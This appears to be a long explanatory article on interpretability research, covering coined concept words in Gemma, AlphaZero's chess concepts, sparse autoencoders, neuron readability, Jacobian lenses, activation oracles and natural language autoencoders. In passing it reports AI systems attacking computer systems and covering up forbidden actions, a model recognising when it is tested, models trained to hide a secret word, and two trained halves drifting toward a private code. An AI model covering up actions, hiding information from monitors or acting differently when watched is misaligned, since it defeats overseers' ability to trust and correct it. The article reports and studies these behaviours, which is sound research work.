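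One new word stood for single-sentence answers, and when the researchers asked for synonyms, Gemma's list included "lack". They thought this was a mistake but tried it anyway. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8:

(15.8 − 42.9) ÷ (1.2 − 42.9) = 0.65, or 65%

The main experiment gave these scores on new questions, where a score above 100% means that the answers went further than the training examples:

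| Kind of answer | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long definitions mostly worked nearly as well as the new words. The clear exception was the habit of using "like", which the new word fully reproduced but its definition mostly did not.

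Plug-in evaluation tests how a definition affects a model, but a definition can work on a model without informing a person. The word "lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4, yet no English speaker would guess that "a lack answer" is a brief one. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The researchers' own label may not have been perfect either. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, reports that asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same clipped tone, so "lack" captured something about the examples that the obvious description left out.

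Most of these words stood for ideas that people already had, so the researchers could tell that "lack" was odd. They also trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable, a property with no simple human definition, and found that showing Gemma examples in the prompt generally failed to control it. People have little to compare the model's definition of such a concept with. Like the chess study, a fuller test would need to measure what people learn, in this case by checking whether those who read the definition can then recognise new cases. According to the summary, nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

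### Concepts from scientific models

Chess is well suited to this research because researchers can use AlphaZero to grade people's answers. In biology, they would have to confirm a concept found in a model of proteins or genes by experiment before anyone could claim to have learned something about nature from it. Three recent projects have not yet reached that stage.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its method extracts features from the model, has a language model propose a biological label for each, and turns each label into a prediction that could prove false. This is the right form for a discovery because researchers can reject a label that fits the examples but makes a false prediction.

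*Genome-Factory* (2025) is a software library for models trained on DNA. It looks for statistical links between a model's features and outside measurements, such as whether a DNA sequence contains a certain motif (a short recurring pattern). The paper calls this an initial step rather than a "fully validated tool for biological discovery". The approach is also better suited to recognising concepts biologists already know than to finding new ones, because a feature that matches no measurement could be a new concept or just noise.

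The knowledge inside such models may also be shallower than their performance suggests. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compares Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. It reports that both contain plenty of organised biological knowledge but little about regulation, meaning which genes control which others, so people can't learn much about regulation from either model.

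### Could a concept be impossible to translate?

A scientific model might also find something that fits no human category. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system sifts through medical records, weather, traffic and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It classifies some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of it. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. But it might cut across "disease", "weather" and every other category that people use. Cappelen and Dever call this alien content.

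In that example, people at least know that the system is sorting things into a category. The paper also describes a hypothetical system that draws maps and keeps redesigning its methods until nobody recognises its mixtures of space, time and politics as maps.

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt that a machine could have concepts people could never understand. Building on W. V. Quine, he asked how somebody could interpret an unknown language. The interpreter has to assume that the speakers are mostly rational and mostly right about their surroundings, and then match what they say to what is happening around them. On this view, successfully interpreting a creature is our only evidence that it has concepts, so we would have no reason to call something a conceptual scheme if we could never translate it.

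Cappelen and Dever reply that people might recognise that a system is sorting objects intelligently, yet have no category of their own that sorts them the same way. They add that Davidson's method may not apply to AI at all, since it interprets speakers by their beliefs and desires, which an AI system may not have.

Their first reply is more convincing, and AlphaZero strengthens it. AlphaZero's victories were good evidence that its internal states tracked something important about chess before anybody could say what it was. A system's success can show that it tracks something real even if nobody has translated its concepts. The second reply is riskier, because a follower of Davidson could answer that a system without beliefs or desires has no concepts to translate.

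Davidson's point is still somewhat useful as a warning. Cappelen and Dever themselves describe a man who insists that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because of where its quartz crystals are. Distinguishing alien content in a network from the rock's supposed message takes evidence, which could be the network's success on a task or an intervention showing that the supposed concept contributes to that success. Without such evidence, the claim that the machine has a concept we can't express is as empty as the claim about the rock.

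The paper suggests two ways of dealing with alien content, if it exists. People can look for a concept of their own that does a similar job, as someone might treat "ouch" as though it meant "I am in pain". They can also try to adopt the alien concept, but that takes more than making up a word for it. Suppose "gloobish" means "whatever the system has found when its red light flashes". People could use the word correctly by watching the light without understanding any more than before.

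The new words that Hewitt and colleagues train have the same problem. In arguing for coining such words, they concede that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. The grandmasters did better without a word like "gloobish". After seeing examples, they found some of AlphaZero's moves on their own.

### No word for it yet, or too complex to hold in mind

People might be unable to learn some concepts, however well they are taught. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* describes imaginary humans whose job is to serve ants. The paper is mainly about whether people could give sensible instructions to a far more intelligent AI, but its argument depends on limits to understanding. In one story, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are. But when a fungus strikes, the ants die because the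 humans can't explain infectious disease to them, and a new ant word for "infection" would not have helped.

The analogy assumes that AI could be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, which is the point in dispute. People have writing, mathematics and computers, and they pass on what they learn, so one person doesn't have to hold everything in mind. Conitzer finds it more plausible that culture and help from AI will let human understanding grow without limit than that human brains are already close to the best possible. But on this account, nobody can be confident that people could come to understand everything important.

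Conitzer cites quantum physics as evidence of a limit, since physicists still don't grasp it intuitively after a century. The example can support the opposite conclusion. Physicists teach quantum mechanics to students, calculate with it and predict the results of experiments, even though they can't picture what it describes. They can use the concept to solve new problems, which is all that Schut and colleagues require of a concept.

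The ant comparison does raise one problem that more success stories can't resolve. Conitzer can't give a direct example of something beyond human understanding, because a person would have to understand the example. Any list of machine concepts that people have learned will contain only learnable ones, just as the chess study kept only concepts that a student could learn. A hundred more successes would suggest that people can learn more of these concepts, but wouldn't show whether there is a limit or where it lies.

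Testing people on new cases can help show whether they lack only a word for a concept or lack the capacity to grasp it. If they lack only a word, a good definition and some examples should enable them to recognise new cases without the machine. If the concept is too complex, they may be able to refer to it, and even follow one example at a time, but they will keep failing on new cases. This could happen with a rule that has thousands of interacting conditions. Each condition might be easy to state in plain English, but no wording would let anyone keep the whole rule in mind. Some concepts fall between the two, because people can apply them with pencil and paper or a computer program, though not at a glance.

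One failed lesson doesn't show whether a concept is beyond people or was taught badly. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts, perhaps because those were too complex, but perhaps because four examples were too few or the new puzzles happened to be harder. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. If scores on those five concepts then rose, the teaching was at fault. If scores did not rise after many hours and several teaching methods, while a student network kept improving on the same examples, a human limit would become the more likely explanation, though a better teacher could still disprove it.

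## Splitting internal states into readable parts

The chess researchers searched AlphaZero for one concept at a time. Many interpretability researchers have wanted a more complete method that splits a network's internal states into parts people can read one by one. From about 2020, most of them believed this was hard because networks themselves seemed to mix unrelated concepts together. In late 2026, several researchers argued that much of this apparent mixing came from old network designs and poor tools.

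### Why single neurons looked unreadable

The artificial neuron is the natural part to start with. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of them. A neuron computes one number from the activation that reaches it, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that number, and adds the result to the activation. When the number is far from zero, researchers say the neuron fires. Neurons are therefore different from the numbers that make up an activation, and there are more of them. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer and 768 numbers in each activation.

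Some neurons in a network seem to fire for only one concept, but many fire for several. Researchers call neurons of the second kind polysemantic. Because of them, people can't read a network by listing one concept per neuron. In a well-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, a single neuron fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

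The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of them. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 10,000 neurons form about 50 million. However, concepts can interfere with each other. If a cat is sitting on a chair, all three neurons fire whether or not there is bread as well. The scheme therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time. It also makes single neurons nearly useless to a reader, since neuron 1 fires for both cats and chairs.

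A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two concepts, food as (1, 1) and sport as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but this isn't superposition, because the network has as many neurons as concepts and the two directions don't interfere. Someone who looked at the directions instead of the individual neurons could clearly tell the concepts apart.

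### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do use superposition, researchers have to recover the combinations before they can read anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. For an activation x, its first half computes a strength for each feature in a dictionary, f₁ to fₘ, and sets any negative strengths to zero. Its second half multiplies each feature's direction, d₁ to dₘ, by its strength and adds the results to a fixed starting point b:

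x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts both halves to make the following total as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation, and the second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has entries, so without the penalty the autoencoder could rebuild activations from large, meaningless mixtures of features. Each direction must also have length 1, or the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

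For example, the activation might be (4, 3), with b at zero, and the dictionary might contain three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the earlier food direction, (0.8, 0.6). The first two directions can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 4 and 3, which add up to 7. The food direction can do it alone with a strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

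The autoencoder would do slightly better still by lowering the food strength to 4.95. That adds an error of 0.0025 but cuts the penalty to 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. The penalty thus makes the autoencoder understate how strongly a feature is present. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

The method had some successes. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers. Researchers had already found neurons there that detect curves at various angles, but some angles were missing. The autoencoders found features for some of the missing angles and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler pieces.

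### Labelling the features

A trained autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages where it is strongest and ask a language model what the passages have in common. To score the label, they give it to a second language model along with new passages, and ask where the feature should appear or how strong it should be at each token. The score measures how well those guesses match the feature's actual activity.

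A label can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a feature activates on quantities such as "200 g", and most of the quantities in the test passages come from recipes. The label "cooking" would accurately predict when the feature activates in those passages, but not in a chemistry textbook. The score also doesn't measure whether any later layer uses the feature.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, probes and even some intervention methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose numbers are random. It compares this to a 2009 study in which scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions. The scientists had run so many comparisons, without correcting for the number,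 that some came out positive by chance.

A random network still receives real text, so some of the patterns may come from the text. Either way, a readable label is weak evidence that the network learned the concept. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For a set of labels, the obvious check is whether they score clearly higher on the trained network than on a random copy.

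### What went wrong with the autoencoders

The rebuilt activations left out a lot. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated how much worse a language model performs when an autoencoder's rebuilt versions replace the activations at one layer. The model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power.

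Researchers could miss this because they reported the damage as a change in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Reducing a large model's loss slightly takes a great deal of computing power, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the point seemed true but that converting loss into computing power is difficult. He guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful.

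In March 2025, Nanda's team reported a test of whether autoencoder features were useful for detecting harmful requests to a language model, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. Ordinary probes detected them almost perfectly. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests, and the team scaled back its work on the method. The test was fair but narrow, because the main attraction of an autoencoder is that it might find something nobody thought to look for. However, autoencoders trained twice on the same network find partly different features, which weakens that attraction.

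In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. It would work on problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested. Adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better there than more complex methods.

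### The case that networks are already clean

Some researchers had meanwhile gone back to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a language model's computations takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features. If so, the autoencoder may be unnecessary.

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to discover that evidence.

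Part of the argument is an experiment on InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions stood for broader concepts. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks mixed unrelated concepts because they ran short of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the most mixed, so the result is good evidence that something else made the original so hard to read.

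In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as a way to store the feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata has since re-examined the example and found that no later neuron recovers the feature, and knows of no other published example with the right structure.

Earlier studies found neurons in language models much less interpretable than the new essay does. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new essay gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, so Cammarata counts the two signs as separate cases. About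 90% of these cases had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains many odd neurons by what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things as training goes on. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. The explanation is plausible for that neuron because the steps are visible during training. It is riskier to apply to a finished network, since a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Cammarata calls the account a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure changes with how many weak firings one includes.

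### Measuring neurons in one model

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer numbers for another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts: each layer contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They began by asking how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

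Tigges and colleagues studied what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons make it fire and which later neurons use its output, then sorting its firings into groups with similar connections. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, was mainly about Colorado but had a rare second role involving tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

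AI agents also experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, even a description as loose as "American places" would separate those passages from most random text.

In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in values that a language model had guessed from the neuron's description. When the neuron was firing strongly, the guesses reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. A description that merely sounded right would be unlikely to do this. In another test, a language model used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

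The descriptions are most accurate for the strongest firings, which the model also depends on most. Most of a neuron's influence came from values in its top or bottom 3%.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Most earlier work labelled a neuron by the passages that make it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what the neuron adds to the activation. They read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns internal states into words. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

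One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and for one about password-cracking software, which is called John the Ripper. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. Judged only by its inputs, it looks like a clear example of a polysemantic neuron, and an automated description based on those inputs didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different passages, because it can subtract its fixed list as well as add it.

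Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other reasons researchers had for giving up on neurons. One was that concepts seemed to change form from layer to layer, but when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The other was that models spread facts over many neurons, which they confirmed. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact.

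In a companion post (Part 2), Shone and Dunlap used neurons for several practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than such classifiers in similar tests at DeepMind, but neurons need no training or labels. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

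### Objections

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports measurements on 23 open models. It applies the same limit as Tigges and colleagues, a 2.9% rise in loss, and asks how many neurons each model needs per token to stay within it. Larger models need a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises:

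| Model family | Parameters, smallest and largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The 7.8% figure from Tigges and colleagues is also lower than all of these shares partly because of how they counted. Their model has one expert that handles every token, and they left it untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% when ranking all the neurons together and keeping the strongest. inneratom-ai raises another possibility, that neurons in mixtures of experts look selective because the router sends each expert similar tokens. In two such models, grouping tokens by a simple automatic method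 made the neurons look almost as selective, but nobody has run this check on the model that Goodfire used.

This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, but it means that a model can be clean in Cammarata's sense and still use far too many neurons at once for a person to follow.

The choice of text for testing neuron descriptions matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want to interpret models largely to anticipate unexpected behaviour, which unusual prompts are most likely to cause. It proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on strange tokens known to upset models, on attempts to get around safety training, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. If the descriptions fail on such text, they will be least reliable for anticipating unexpected behaviour. The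 paper also suggests that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

According to the same post, outsiders cannot tell whether the results hold for the leading laboratories' private models, but at least some of the methods will probably carry over. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so size alone is unlikely to stop the methods from working. But the laboratories could have designed or trained their models differently.

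*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neurons gave a less complete account of the network, and people found them harder to understand. This may be true only of early designs, given what Cammarata found when retraining InceptionV1.

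Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the activations that pass from layer to layer but not in the neurons, which could reconcile much of the evidence. Thousands of neurons in every layer write to the same short activation, so the pressure to save space is far greater there. Using superposition in both places would also create too much interference. On this view, the entries of an activation can be as hard to read as they seem, and probes and directions remain necessary, but the neurons that write to it are mostly clear. This fits the 2026 results better than the claim that the idea of superposition was wrong from the start.

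### From readable parts to the whole

Even if every neuron had an accurate one-line description, there would be too many descriptions for people to read in practice. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to predict one token nearly as well as usual. Reading their descriptions at one per second would take more than three days, and a typical answer contains hundreds of tokens. Another AI system could summarise the descriptions, but then people would have to trust the summary.

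Descriptions of the parts also leave out how the parts combine. If a model answers a dangerous question, a reader might learn that neurons for chemistry, danger and homework all fired, but not why homework outweighed danger, or whether a small change to the question would have reversed the result. The same problem applies to the facts that Shone and Dunlap studied, because many neurons contribute to each fact and no single description contains it. A list of parts wouldn't explain why training produced a particular combination either, or what further training would do to it.

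Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely, by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also expects written reasoning to reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

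These reasons are mainly about urgency, so they don't count against the new evidence that neurons are readable. But Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Turning internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

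## Translating internal states into sentences

The simplest tools for turning internal activity into text produce a list of likely words. Newer ones answer questions about an activation or describe it in whole sentences.

### Reading an activation as a list of words

A language model's last step converts its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same conversion to activations from earlier layers, a method now known as the logit lens. It shows roughly which token the model would predict next if it stopped at that layer. But the method assumes that every layer stores information in the same form, and its results get worse at earlier layers.

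Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July. If you change an activation slightly, the last layer's activations also change, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. The researchers average the Jacobians over many tokens, all the tokens that follow each one, and 1,000 prompts. The averaged table, J, then stands in for all the layers that the activation h has yet to pass through:

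word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and W is its table for converting a final activation into token scores.

In a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes a general tendency to talk about a concept with the concept's role in that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps the general tendency. In a toy case with two numbers per activation and three prompts, ignoring the rescaling, a small increase in the first number raises the score of "Japan" by 1, 2 and 3 times that increase in the three prompts. A small increase in the second number changes the score by 4, −4 and 0 times the increase. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens gives "Japan" a score of 2 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 6 for the activation (3, 4). The second number adds nothing to the score because its effects depend on the prompt and cancel out in the average.

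*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why this works. The averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear prediction of the output from the activation. The error depends on how far the activations are from a normal distribution and how nonlinear the later layers are.

In one example on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, the question is how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The top word in the lens is "spiders", which isn't in the question. An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip such intermediate steps and go straight to the answer.

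Researchers also used the lens to intervene on the model's activations. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction in the activations with an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

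The lens captures only a small part of what an activation contains, but that part has a large influence on what the model says. The researchers obtained a fuller representation of each concept by asking the model about it, then split that representation into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder worked in 5%.

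Its output is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. *R-lens* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to errors that build up as the calculation works backwards from the last layer, and reduces them by treating some of the calculation's quantities as constants. For a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, this lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the original lens first showed it at layer 14.

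Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) addressed noise in the averaging itself. The original lens gives every token the same weight, though some produce very noisy Jacobians. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens correction and filters out spurious words. The result is still one table per layer, and in their tests it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version.

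All these lenses score single tokens, so the concept "black hole" may show up only as "black". Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, have the model complete such fragments into phrases, then rank the phrases by comparing their representations with the original activation. They tested this on 2,400 prompts that hinted at a phrase without stating it. Starting from the R-lens, the method ranked the right phrase in the top ten 54.5% of the time, averaged over five models. Most failures happened because the model never generated the right phrase. When the researchers added it to the candidates, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time.

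### Asking questions about an activation

A list of words doesn't explain how the words relate to each other. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about an activation, which it receives as part of its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and give it a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the first three question marks reserves a place for one activation. After the copy's second layer, they rescale the target's activation v and add it to the activation h at that place:

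new h = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

The bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. For v = (0, 10), the oracle receives (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

The training data was about a million questions with known answers. Some were about instructions the target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about texts people had labelled. The rest asked for up to 20 tokens before or after the point the activation came from, and the text itself supplied the answer.

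Researchers have no such answer key for what a model has worked out but not written down, so an oracle has to learn from questions they can already answer and then generalise to those they can't. This sometimes works. Karvonen's team tested oracles on 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

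An oracle can also answer questions with known answers by inferring the likely surrounding text, without reading anything about the model's own processing. To try to prevent this, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle saw only activations from the first part. On the researchers' own benchmark, where 0 is chance, this raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435. However, they knew the answers only because the model had gone on to write down the rest of its reasoning.

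Oracles also guess confidently. Bauer and colleagues reduced this by asking each question ten times and keeping only answers that at least 80% of the attempts agreed on. In the secret-word test, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle then answered only about a fifth of the questions. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions a safety test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle may also fail to mention a concept present in the activation.

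### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders need neither questions nor an answer key, since their training rewards accurate rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of the target model, a verbalizer that writes the description and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from it:

1. Record an activation h at one layer of the target model, often about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
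2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token. Replace the list of numbers for that token with the activation, multiplied by a constant.
3. Let the verbalizer write its description, usually four or five short passages.
4. Give the description to the reconstructor, which has only the target model's layers up to the one where h came from. A last linear step turns its final activation into the rebuilt version, ĥ.

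The loss is the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The two halves learn in different ways. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with the description as the input and the original activation as the correct output. A slight change to its internal numbers slightly changes ĥ, so the training procedure can calculate which changes will reduce the error.

Training can't trace the error back through the verbalizer's choice of words, because there is nothing halfway between "rabbit" and "mouse". The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor turns one description into (0.8, 0.6) and another into (0, 1). Their squared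 errors are 0.08 and 0.40, so training makes the first description more likely and the second less likely.

An untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never encountered a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start before the main training. They cut texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

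The loss does not require the text to be readable, so the two halves could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore penalise the verbalizer when its word choices drift from those of a reference model. The penalty is a KL divergence, the average of log(p ÷ q) over the tokens the verbalizer writes, where p is the probability it currently gives a token and q is the probability the reference model gives it. A token with q = 0.2 and p = 0.8 contributes log 4, or about 1.39. The descriptions stayed readable, though their writing quality still declined during training.

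The warm start may also bias the descriptions. Its prompt has Claude imagine another model's processing, which the researchers say "deliberately leads the witness". The verbalizer thus learns what a plausible description looks like before it learns much about reading activations, and it keeps the style of Claude's summaries through the end of training. The researchers tried to limit the bias by using mostly ordinary text instead of chats, but did not study it carefully.

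The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbalizer also generates up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

The main advantage of an NLA over an oracle is that nobody has to know what to ask. If someone asks an oracle whether a model represents a user as Russian, the question suggests an answer. An NLA explanation that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. Bauer and colleagues also expect NLAs to become a better starting point for training oracles. So far, though, Fraser-Taliente's team has found that training a model to reproduce the preceding text often works about as well and takes less compute.

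### A planned rhyme and replies in Russian

The experiment in which editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time had some outside support from the start. Earlier researchers, using other methods, had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans the same rhyme after reading the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". In the edited description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference, Δ, gave the direction to add at the line break:

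Δ = ĥ from the edited description − ĥ from the original
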